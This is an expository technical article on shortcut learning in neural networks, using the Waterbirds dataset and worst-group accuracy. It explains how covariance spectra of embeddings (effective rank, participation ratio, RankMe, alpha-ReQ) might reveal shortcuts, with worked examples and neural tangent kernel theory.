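# Detecting shortcut learning in evaluation data from the spectrum of embeddings

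## Shortcuts, evaluation data and embeddings

In machine learning, a *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right label in the available data but does not define the task. A model that relies on the cue does well on that data but fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from many fields. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, rare words in text and demographic attributes among the cues that models exploit in the same way.

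Accuracy cannot reveal shortcut learning when the evaluation data contains the same cue as the training data. Some researchers therefore examine a model's embeddings, the numbers it computes before its answer, to find out whether a shortcut changes how those numbers vary across inputs.

### Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

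The bird is the *core feature*, which defines the task and stays predictive when the shortcut does not. The background is the shortcut, and its association with the label in this dataset is a *spurious correlation*. An example is *bias-aligned* if the shortcut points to the right label, as with a mallard on a lake, and *bias-conflicting* if it points to the wrong one, as with a mallard in a bamboo forest. The share of bias-aligned examples in a dataset is its *bias ratio*, which is 95% here.

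Which feature is core depends on the task and can't be determined from the images alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses the same birds as its running example, points out that if the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The survey also distinguishes correlations that hold in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those that arise in sampling (for example, if only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature), and a model can learn either kind.

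Researchers use the word "shortcut" in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to the decision rule that uses the cue, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure under new conditions, some by its non-causal link to the label, and some by how easily an adversary can disturb it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a probabilistic definition, in which the spurious part of the input carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. Waterbirds fits this definition only loosely, because the species determines the label and the background adds no information, so the background helps only a network that cannot yet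 identify the bird reliably. Using "shortcut" for the cue is practical because one can then say that a dataset contains a shortcut and a given model ignores it.

### What a test set with the same cue hides

Developers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A network could classify the images by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. All three rules would work on a test set drawn from the same pool, so test accuracy would not show which one the network had learned. The network they trained had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance on images where location no longer matched the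 label.

The same thing happens in an invented test set of 2,000 bird images, where the background matches the bird type in 95% of them. Of two invented models, one uses only the background and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water. The other uses only the bird and gets 94% of the images right in every group.

| Group | Images | Background-only model: correct | Bird-only model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
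| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 950 | 893 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 950 | 893 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| All images | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,880 (94%) |
| Lowest group accuracy | | 0% | 94% |

The background-only model's overall accuracy is one point higher than the other model's, even though it uses no information about the birds. The bottom row gives the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy over the groups formed by combining the label with the shortcut attribute. This metric clearly separates the two models. A balanced test set with 500 images in each group would also separate them, because the background-only model's accuracy would drop to 50%.

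Real networks fall between the two columns. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set but weighted the groups by their training shares when averaging, so their average is close to what a 95%-aligned test set would give. A network trained in the standard way, by minimising average loss, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training early, the average was still 93.8%, but the worst group fell to 6.7%, not far from the invented background-only model. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, standard training gave 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

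Worst-group accuracy reveals only failures related to the attributes that define the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the composition of the minority groups. For Waterbirds, it altered the mix of species within them. One method scored slightly higher than its competitor on the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% under such a shift.

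### Embeddings and their spread

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The *embedding* of an input is the list, or vector, of activations that a chosen layer produces for it, usually the last layer before the output. The *head* is the final classifier that turns this embedding into a prediction, typically by computing a weighted sum of its numbers for each class. In ResNet-50, the image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained, the last embedding before the head has 2,048 numbers.

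If we treat those numbers as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a test set is a cloud of points. The idea is the same in three dimensions, which are easier to picture. To find the variance of the cloud in a given direction, we draw a straight line through the middle of the cloud in that direction and move every point to the nearest place on the line. The variance measures how widely the points are then spread along the line. A cloud shaped like a pencil has a lot of variance along its length and little across it, while a cloud shaped like a ball has the same amount in every direction.

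Suppose the network puts all pictures with water at one end of the cloud and all pictures with forest at the other. The variance along the line between the two ends is then large. The cloud also has some width in other directions if the network separates long bills from short ones and dark plumage from pale, but it is thin if the network discards those differences.

The *covariance spectrum* lists these variances in descending order. The first is the variance along the direction in which the cloud is longest, the second is the variance along the longest direction at right angles to that one, and so on. *TRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, describes summary numbers of this kind as measures of how evenly variance is allocated across the spectrum. Subtracting the average embedding first ensures that the cloud's position does not affect the spectrum. *How Strong Is the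 Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does this for its measurements on language-model outputs, so they describe the shape of the spread and leave out the direction that all the embeddings share. The spectrum does not show which feature of the images varies along each direction. A large first value means that the images differ greatly in some respect, which might be the water or the bill.

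### Presence, encoding and reliance

One can look for a shortcut in the dataset, the embeddings or the predictions. A shortcut is *present* in a dataset if the cue predicts the label, which one can check without a model. The embeddings *encode* the shortcut if one can recover the cue from them, for example with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings. *Reliance* is the degree to which a model's predictions change when the shortcut changes but the core features do not. For example, if the prediction changes when the same gull is pasted onto a forest instead of a lake, the model relies on the background.

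A network does not always rely on a cue that correlates with the label in its training data. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit went together in 99% of the training images. When the task was to recognise the digit, accuracy on a balanced evaluation set was 50.34%, against 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to recognise the colour and the digit was the cue, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% after unbiased training. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but accuracy was much lower only in the first. Nam and colleagues conclude that a network learns a cue as a shortcut only when the cue is easier to learn than the target. Reliance also varied among the sound classifiers in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026). Models trained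 with an accompanying context sound generally lost recall when that sound was missing from the test clips, but dog sounds paired with a clock gave no evidence of shortcut learning.

The gap between encoding and reliance matters more for work with embeddings. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds, with 95% alignment between background and label. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the background was replaced by plain grey. A network trained on balanced data got 94.7% on the grey images, so the first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. They then kept the embeddings fixed and retrained only the head on a small set of images in which background and label were uncorrelated, which raised worst-group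 accuracy sharply. The model's reliance on the background had changed, but its embeddings, and therefore their spectrum, had not.

Researchers disagree about how completely last-layer retraining removes a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Other work supports the distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports that how strongly a clinical model encodes a sensitive attribute is a poor measure of how much the model may use it, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models' sentence representations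 can encode linguistic properties that the task does not need. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), information may also affect a model's output before a linear probe can easily read it, so a failed probe at one layer does not rule out that the model uses the information.

### A test without group labels

Worst-group accuracy exposes reliance well, but it needs a background label for every test image, which is the main reason to look for an alternative. Nam and colleagues stress that this labelling takes a lot of labour and that the labellers must already understand the bias. For the pneumonia classifier, somebody would have had to think of the metal token first. The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are added. In a supplementary experiment on the celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues combined one label with five attributes and had 64 groups. Small groups give noisy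 estimates. With 50 images, as in the table above, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Methods that avoid group labels in training still need them for validation. Kirichenko and colleagues note that *Just Train Twice* (2021) and related methods choose their settings using a validation set rich in minority-group examples.

The spectrum is appealing because it can be computed without labels. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, reported that spurious correlations push networks towards embeddings with a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. If the background nearly determines the label, the network may do little to separate images that differ in other ways. Its embeddings would then vary along fewer directions, and the spectrum would show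 a lower effective rank. An evaluator could therefore run the test images through the model, compute the spectrum of their embeddings and treat an unexpectedly low effective rank as a reason to look for a shortcut.

Park and colleagues used rank for a different purpose. They lowered the rank of one network to make it more biased, then used its mistakes to find the bias-conflicting examples. Their evidence also comes from comparing networks trained at different bias ratios, whereas an evaluator usually has one model and no unbiased model to compare it with. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cautions that the spurious correlations a model has learned may not be evident from geometric analysis alone. The grey-background experiment gives a reason to take this warning seriously, because that network had kept information about the birds as well as the background, and embeddings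 that encode both need not be concentrated in a few directions.

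## Computing the spectrum and its summary numbers

An evaluator starts by choosing a set of examples, a model to embed them and a layer to take the embeddings from. The rest is routine linear algebra, but researchers do it in several ways that give different numbers for the same data.

### Examples, model and layer

The examples should be the same for every model in a comparison. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) uses one fixed pool of held-out text for all the language models it compares, so the text cannot cause a difference between two spectra. If a set of images contains both waterbirds and landbirds, part of the variance comes from the difference between the two classes, which any competent classifier produces. Computing a separate spectrum for each class removes that part but requires class labels. The number of examples limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues, because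 N centred embeddings vary along at most N − 1 directions. The 50 waterbirds on land in the invented test set could therefore give at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues, even in a layer with 2,048 numbers.

The embeddings can come from the model under test or from an independent encoder, a network trained for another purpose. If an evaluator passes the 2,000 bird images through an independent encoder, the spectrum is the same whether the classifier under test is the background-only model or the bird-only model, because the computation uses neither. The spectrum therefore can't show what the classifier relies on, but it can show how varied the images are. If even an independent encoder spreads them over few directions, a low effective rank in the classifier's own embeddings is less surprising.

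The spectrum still depends on which independent encoder is used. *TRL-Bench* ran 20 encoders on tables under one protocol and found that general text encoders often did best where the table's wording carried a strong signal, while specialised table encoders did best where their training resembled the task. The bird images would look uniform in the embeddings of an encoder that responds mainly to backgrounds, but varied in those of one that responds to plumage. Encoders also differ in width, and a matrix of 384-dimensional embeddings cannot have a rank above 384.

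For a classifier, the obvious layer to use is the last one before the head, because the head computes its prediction from that layer alone. Earlier layers can have quite different spectra. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) measured how steeply the spectrum falls off in nine image networks. In the middle layers, it mostly fell off slowly in convolutional networks and steeply in vision transformers. The values were similar only in the deepest layers. In the 36-layer language models that Liu and colleagues trained, the deepest layer they stored gave the best early prediction of how much text a training run would need, while early and middle layers gave weak or contradictory signals.

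Transformers add another choice because they produce a vector for every token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image). In *TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) treated every token as an observation, so their 1,000 images of 197 tokens each gave 197,000 embeddings of 384 numbers. The resulting spectrum mixes differences between images with differences between patches of the same image. A shortcut such as the background concerns the whole image, so the one vector per image that the head receives is the better starting point for finding it.

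### From embeddings to eigenvalues

The evaluator now stacks the N embeddings as the rows of a matrix $Z$ with $d$ columns, one for each number in the embedding. Subtracting each column's average from that column gives the centred matrix $X$. The covariance matrix is then

$$C = \frac{1}{N} X^\top X,$$

a $d \times d$ table whose diagonal holds the variance of each column and whose other entries record how pairs of columns vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the covariance spectrum. Many researchers divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$, which multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor.

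The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $X$, which a standard matrix decomposition gives directly, contain the same information because $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / N$. Each eigenvalue is a variance, so each singular value is proportional to the corresponding standard deviation.

Here is an example small enough to do by hand, with eight images and four numbers per embedding:

| Image | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number | 4th number |
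|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| F | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| G | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| H | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. The squares in the four columns add up to 32, 16, 8 and 8, and dividing by eight gives variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying any two columns entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero, so the columns are uncorrelated and their variances are the eigenvalues. In real embeddings the columns are correlated, so the computer first has to rotate the axes to remove the correlations.

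The last step before summarising the spectrum is to divide each eigenvalue by the total, which gives its share of the variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. The shares here are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. They describe the shape of the spectrum but not its scale, so the choice between $N$ and $N-1$ no longer matters.

### The summary numbers

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), worked on problems in signal processing in which a program adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. The ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not zero. It is a whole number, so it jumps and gives a numerical optimiser nothing to follow. Roy and Vetterli replaced it with the exponential of an entropy:

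$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

In the example, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 2 × 0.125 × 2.079 = 1.213, and its exponential is 3.36. This exponential is one measure of effective dimensionality, which Del Giudice (2020) describes as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. By this measure, the eight embeddings are about as spread out as a cloud with equal variance in 3.36 orthogonal directions.

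Effective rank ranges from 1, when only one value in the spectrum is nonzero, to the ordinary rank, when all the nonzero values are equal. Rescaling or rotating all the embeddings together does not change it. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a four-by-four correlation matrix that has one parameter. By their formula, the effective rank is 4 when the parameter is 0, 3.08 when it is 0.5 and 1.92 when it is 0.8, while the ordinary rank stays at 4.

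Other summaries weight the same eigenvalues differently. The table gives six of them for the example and for an invented second spectrum, in which one direction has half of the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally.

| Summary | Formula | Spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 | One large, 1,000 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$ | 3.36 | 63 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$ | 2.91 | 4.0 |
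| Stable rank | $\sum \lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| 95%-variance rank | smallest $k$ with $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k \ge 0.95 \sum \lambda_i$ | 4 | 901 |
| Gap between the first two | $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2) / \sum \lambda_i$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Decay exponent $\alpha$ | $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, from a fitted line | 1.08 | 0 from the second eigenvalue on |

The measures can differ widely, as the second spectrum shows. Its participation ratio is only 4.0, because squaring the eigenvalues makes the small ones contribute almost nothing to the sum. Its effective rank is 63, because the entropy still counts them. Stable rank depends only on the first eigenvalue's share of the variance, so it is 2 for both spectra. For any spectrum, stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank. Stable rank and the participation ratio are better for checking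 whether one strong direction dominates the embeddings, because effective rank also changes with the many small eigenvalues, which noise can inflate.

The 95%-variance rank depends even more on the tail. It is always a whole number, and it does not reflect how the variance is distributed among the directions it counts. For example, the rank is 4 for four equal eigenvalues and also for eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

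The gap between the first two eigenvalues is the most specific of these summaries. It is large when one direction stands out, as might happen with a shortcut that has two values, such as water and land. But if the top two directions carry equal variance, the gap is zero, even if together they hold all of it. The gap is divided by the total variance because the raw difference $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$ quadruples when the embeddings double in size.

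The decay exponent is the slope, with its sign reversed, of a straight line fitted to the eigenvalues plotted against their position in the list, with logarithmic scales on both axes. An exponent of 0 means equal variance in every direction, and a large exponent means the eigenvalues drop steeply. *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (He and Ozay, 2022) treats the exponent as a scale running from "whitened" features, where it is 0, to "collapsed" ones, where the network maps all inputs to the same vector.

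The exponent depends on which eigenvalues are fitted. In the small example, all four give 1.08 and the first three give 1.23. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) starts the fit at the tenth eigenvalue and stops at 90% of the embedding's width. Liu and colleagues use positions 100 to 200 for their smallest language models and 400 to 800 for their largest, to measure the tail beyond the features the model has already learned. These ranges suit the two studies' purposes, but they make the exponent a poor detector of a single dominant direction. A line fitted from the tenth eigenvalue onwards has the same slope whether the first eigenvalue holds 5% of the variance or 95%, provided that the fitted eigenvalues keep their proportions.

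### RankMe and α-ReQ

Two of these summaries became well known under other names, as measures of the quality of a model's embeddings in self-supervised learning. In this kind of training, a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by producing similar embeddings for two crops of the same photograph. Without labels, developers can't easily tell whether a training run has succeeded.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed judging embeddings by their effective rank. Their measure, also called RankMe, applies Roy and Vetterli's formula to the singular values of the uncentred embedding matrix and adds a tiny constant to each singular value's share of the total for numerical stability. They estimated it from 25,600 images. When they chose training settings by the highest RankMe, the models' accuracy averaged less than half a percentage point below that of models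 chosen using labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

RankMe values from different papers can describe different layers. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe at the output of the *projector*, a small network that processes the main network's output during training and that developers discard afterwards. They call the projector's output "embeddings" and the main network's output "representations". Arputharaj and colleagues compute RankMe on the main network's output because public repositories typically don't include the projector.

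α-ReQ is the decay exponent. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from recordings of the visual cortex in mice and macaques, where the variance along the n-th direction falls off roughly as 1/n, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. They argue mathematically that a large exponent slows down the training of a linear classifier on the embeddings, while a small one loosens the bound on its error with new data. In their experiments the best embeddings generally had exponents near 1.

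α-ReQ assumes that the spectrum follows a power law, but Garrido and colleagues found that this assumption fails at the projector's output. In one test, they used RankMe and α-ReQ to choose the learning rate for VICReg, a self-supervised method. Choosing with RankMe gave a model with 59.7% accuracy on ImageNet, as good as choosing with labels, while choosing with α-ReQ gave one with 36.2%. On datasets other than ImageNet, α-ReQ did slightly better than RankMe on average at the projector's output, though its worst failures were larger.

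Neither measure has a threshold below which an evaluator should suspect a shortcut. Garrido and colleagues recommend RankMe only for comparing runs of the same training method, and they consider a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the best training accuracy a linear head can reach rises with the rank of the embeddings, but stops rising once the rank exceeds the number of classes. A network could therefore separate two kinds of bird well even with embeddings of very low rank.

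In the largest comparison so far, Arputharaj and colleagues tested label-free measures on 260 vision models and six datasets, and found that the reliability of every measure depended on the architecture and the training objective. The best predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimensionality, which they estimate from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours rather than from the covariance spectrum. They suspect that effective rank is good at detecting collapse but poor at measuring quality, because it counts every high-variance direction, including those that carry no information about the class. The same objection applies to shortcut detection, since a network could have a reassuringly high effective rank because its embeddings vary with lighting and camera angle.

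### Which convention a figure uses

Roy and Vetterli's formula can be applied to any matrix, and the effective rank depends on which one is used. The shares come from the eigenvalues if the formula is applied to the covariance matrix, and from the singular values if it is applied to the matrix of embeddings, as in RankMe. In the small example, the singular values are 5.66, 4, 2.83 and 2.83, and their shares are 0.369, 0.261, 0.185 and 0.185. These give an effective rank of about 3.83, compared with 3.36 from the eigenvalues. An evaluator who computed 3.36 for one model and read 3.83 in a paper about another might conclude that the second model's variance is spread more evenly, when the two spectra could be identical.

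Taking square roots reduces the ratio of large eigenvalues to small ones, so the singular-value version is never lower than the eigenvalue version for the same centred data. The difference depends on the spectrum. For the invented spectrum with one large and 1,000 small eigenvalues, the singular-value version is 928 and the eigenvalue version is 63.

Real models can show an even larger difference. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) computed both versions for the 14th of 28 layers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 numbers per embedding. The eigenvalue version was 1.06 and RankMe was 120.13. A single direction held 99.5% of the variance, which Wang attributes to "massive activations", a known quirk of language models in which a few activations are far larger than the rest. The model was an ordinary pretrained one with nothing wrong with it, so it would have been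 a mistake to read 1.06 as a sign of collapse or of a shortcut.

Wang then divided each token's vector by its root mean square, so that all vectors had the same length. This raised the eigenvalue version to 308.96 and RankMe to 718.24. In the last layer, the same step hardly changed either number, because the model's final normalisation had already evened out the lengths.

Centring also matters, because skipping it can raise or lower the effective rank. Suppose the first number in each of the eight embeddings were larger by 6. Centring would restore the original table. Without it, the calculation would count the average as variance, the eigenvalues would become 40, 2, 1 and 1, and the effective rank would drop from 3.36 to 1.49. If the fourth number were larger by 1 instead, the uncentred eigenvalues would be 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the effective rank would rise to 3.57.

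Centring the embeddings can even reverse a trend. When Wang trained the language model with a learning rate 15 times too high, the centred version of RankMe fell in all three runs, while the original, uncentred version rose in two. An evaluator watching for a falling rank would have flagged all three runs with the centred version but only one with the original.

Some papers report the entropy without taking its exponential. For the example spectrum, whose effective rank is 3.36, the entropy is 1.21 with natural logarithms, 1.75 with base-2 logarithms, and 0.875 when divided by the largest possible entropy. Kapil and Upla report the entropy and its exponential as separate measures, but the two always rise and fall together, so agreement between them is not independent evidence.

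The name "stable rank" is used for two formulas. Arputharaj and colleagues define it for the embedding matrix as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. With centred data this equals $\sum \lambda_i / \lambda_1$, the formula in the table above. He and Ozay introduced the same measure under the name NE Sum. Kapil and Upla apply the stable rank definition to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, so they get $\sum \lambda_i^2 / \lambda_1^2$. The first formula gives 2 for the example and the second gives 1.375.

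## Why a shortcut can change the spectrum

An example with only two features shows two ways a shortcut can lower the effective rank or the participation ratio. One of them can occur even if the model under test does not rely on the shortcut.

### Two features on two axes

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the cue $c$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. The two bird classes are equally common, and so are the two backgrounds, as in the invented test set of 2,000 images. The product $yc$ is +1 for a bias-aligned image and −1 for a bias-conflicting one, so the correlation between label and cue is $\rho = 2q - 1$, where $q$ is the bias ratio. A bias ratio of 95% gives $\rho = 0.9$, and one of 50% gives $\rho = 0$.

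Suppose that the embedding has only two numbers, $ay$ and $bc$. The first is a core component of size $a$ that follows the label, and the second is a shortcut component of size $b$ that follows the cue. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} a^2 & \rho ab \\ \rho ab & b^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_{1,2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(a^2 + b^2 \pm \sqrt{(a^2 - b^2)^2 + 4\rho^2a^2b^2}\Big).$$

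Putting these into the formula for the participation ratio gives

$$\frac{(a^2+b^2)^2}{a^4 + b^4 + 2\rho^2a^2b^2}.$$

If both components have size 1, the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, and the participation ratio is $2/(1+\rho^2)$. Raising the bias ratio from 50% to 95% lowers the participation ratio from 2 to about 1.10 and the effective rank from 2 to 1.22.

The four groups of images sit at the corners of a square. The bias-aligned images are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), on one diagonal, and the bias-conflicting images are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), on the other. With a bias ratio of 95%, the first diagonal holds 95% of the images and therefore 95% of the variance, which leaves only 5% along the second.

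Real embeddings vary in many other ways, which makes the fall smaller. Suppose there are 20 more directions, each with a variance of 0.1, for differences such as plumage and lighting. As the bias ratio rises from 50% to 95%, the participation ratio then falls by 42%, from 7.3 to 4.2. The effective rank, which is more sensitive to the small directions, falls by only 22%, from 12.6 to 9.9.

### Composition and suppression

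This calculation doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained or how the head uses the embedding. The encoder responds equally strongly to bird and background at every bias ratio, and only the mix of images changes. A head that uses only the first number would classify every image correctly and ignore the background, but the participation ratio on the 95% sample would still be 1.10. In this *composition route*, the correlation in the sample lowers the rank by itself.

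The composition route also affects independent encoders if they encode the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows pairs of Waterbirds images of different-looking birds that CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, places close together mainly because the backgrounds match. The pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common such matches are.

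In the *suppression route*, training changes the encoder. If the background predicts most labels, the network may develop only a weak response to the bird. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 while $b$ is still 1. The core component then has a variance of only 0.04, and the participation ratio is about 1.08 even on a sample where bird and background are uncorrelated.

| Encoder | Sample | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
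|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components intact ($a = b = 1$) | Balanced | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both components intact ($a = b = 1$) | 95% bias-aligned | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Core weakened ($a = 0.2$, $b = 1$) | Balanced | 1, 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Core weakened ($a = 0.2$, $b = 1$) | 95% bias-aligned | 1.03, 0.007 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

On the 95% sample, both encoders have a participation ratio close to 1, and an evaluator who doesn't know what to expect of an intact encoder can't tell them apart. Balancing the sample sets $\rho$ to zero, which removes the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix and leaves $a^2$ and $b^2$ as the eigenvalues. The intact encoder then has a ratio of 2 and the weakened one a ratio of 1.08. If the ratio recovers after balancing, the sample's composition had made it low. A ratio that stays low means that the encoder itself represents one component more strongly,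 but it can't show which one because the formula is symmetric in $a$ and $b$.

For the invented test set, an evaluator could keep all 50 images in each of the two small groups and draw 50 from each of the large ones. The evaluator should compare the spectrum of these 200 images with that of 200 drawn at the original bias ratio, because the number of examples also affects the spectrum. Balancing the groups again requires background labels. Computing one spectrum per class can't replace this comparison, because the label is constant within a class and the core component therefore contributes no variance.

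The same ambiguity affects comparisons between trained networks. A fall in rank at higher bias ratios, like the one Park and colleagues reported, can have either cause unless the networks are compared on the same balanced examples.

Even when the embedding suppresses the core feature, the head may not rely on the shortcut. Without noise, a head could multiply the weak core component by five and classify every bird correctly. But if each component also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weakened core component alone classifies only 84% of birds correctly, and training on biased data favors a head that also uses the background.

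### The neural tangent kernel

The suppression route depends on training favouring the cue, which needs an explanation. Much of the theory starts from the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output for another. Formally, it is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the network's weights. Two photographs of different birds on the same lake may have a high kernel value, because a step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

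For a whole training set, these values form a matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of outputs across the examples, such as "high on water, low on land". For a continuous data distribution, the patterns are called eigenfunctions. In an extremely wide network, the matrix hardly changes during training. With a squared-error loss, the error along the $i$-th pattern then shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the training time and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. The network therefore learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time.

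When only the head is trained, the kernel value for two images is the dot product of their embeddings. The kernel's nonzero eigenvalues are then those of the embeddings' uncentred covariance matrix multiplied by the number of examples, so the embedding spectrum determines how quickly the head learns to use each direction. When the other layers are trained too, the kernel also covers their weights, and its eigenvalues generally don't match those of the embeddings.

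In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network, which has no activation function, on data that form round clusters. Directions towards the centre of a large cluster have large eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, bias-aligned examples form the large clusters, so the network learns what they have in common first.

The two-feature model illustrates this if we treat its two numbers as the input to a linear network. With a bias ratio of 95%, the eigenvalues are 1.9 for the diagonal with the bias-aligned images and 0.1 for the other, so the network learns the first direction 19 times as fast as the second. When it has learned only the first direction, it adds the bird and background components with equal weights, and the two cancel out on bias-conflicting images. It must learn the second direction to classify those images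 correctly.

In this noise-free version, the network eventually learns to use the bird alone. The shortcut persists after training only if the points in each cluster are spread out. According to Lim and colleagues, a direction's final weight is its covariance with the label divided by its eigenvalue, and spread within the clusters increases every eigenvalue by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, the eigenvalues become 2.0 and 0.2, so the first direction loses 5% of its weight and the second loses half. The trained network then gives the bird a weight of 0.725 and the background 0.225. More training would not change these weights, because they minimise the squared error.

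Lim and colleagues also tested a debiasing method that penalises large outputs. Earlier work had blamed shortcuts on the usual classification loss, which tends to push examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. The penalty counteracts this, but Lim and colleagues' analysis shows that the preference for large clusters remains under a squared-error loss, however strong the penalty is.

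These proofs cover only linear networks and clustered data, and the results on learning speed also assume an infinitely wide network. Experiments with other networks gave consistent results. In a small convolutional network, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background in Waterbirds and to a small patch added to images of digits. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels that matched the shortcut aligned better with the kernel's leading eigenvectors than the true labels did. But the researchers chose those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so it is unsurprising that the network learned them easily.

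Lim and colleagues also note that moving a cluster's centre further from the origin increases the corresponding direction's eigenvalue but reduces its final weight. The order of the eigenvalues is therefore a better guide to what a network learns first than to what it relies on after training.

### Simplicity in high-dimensional regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study the model at the end of training. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a shortcut part of equal dimension, such as the blue background behind it. The label depends only on the core part. To measure how much the model relies on the shortcut, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, such as a truck, keep the same background, and compute how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

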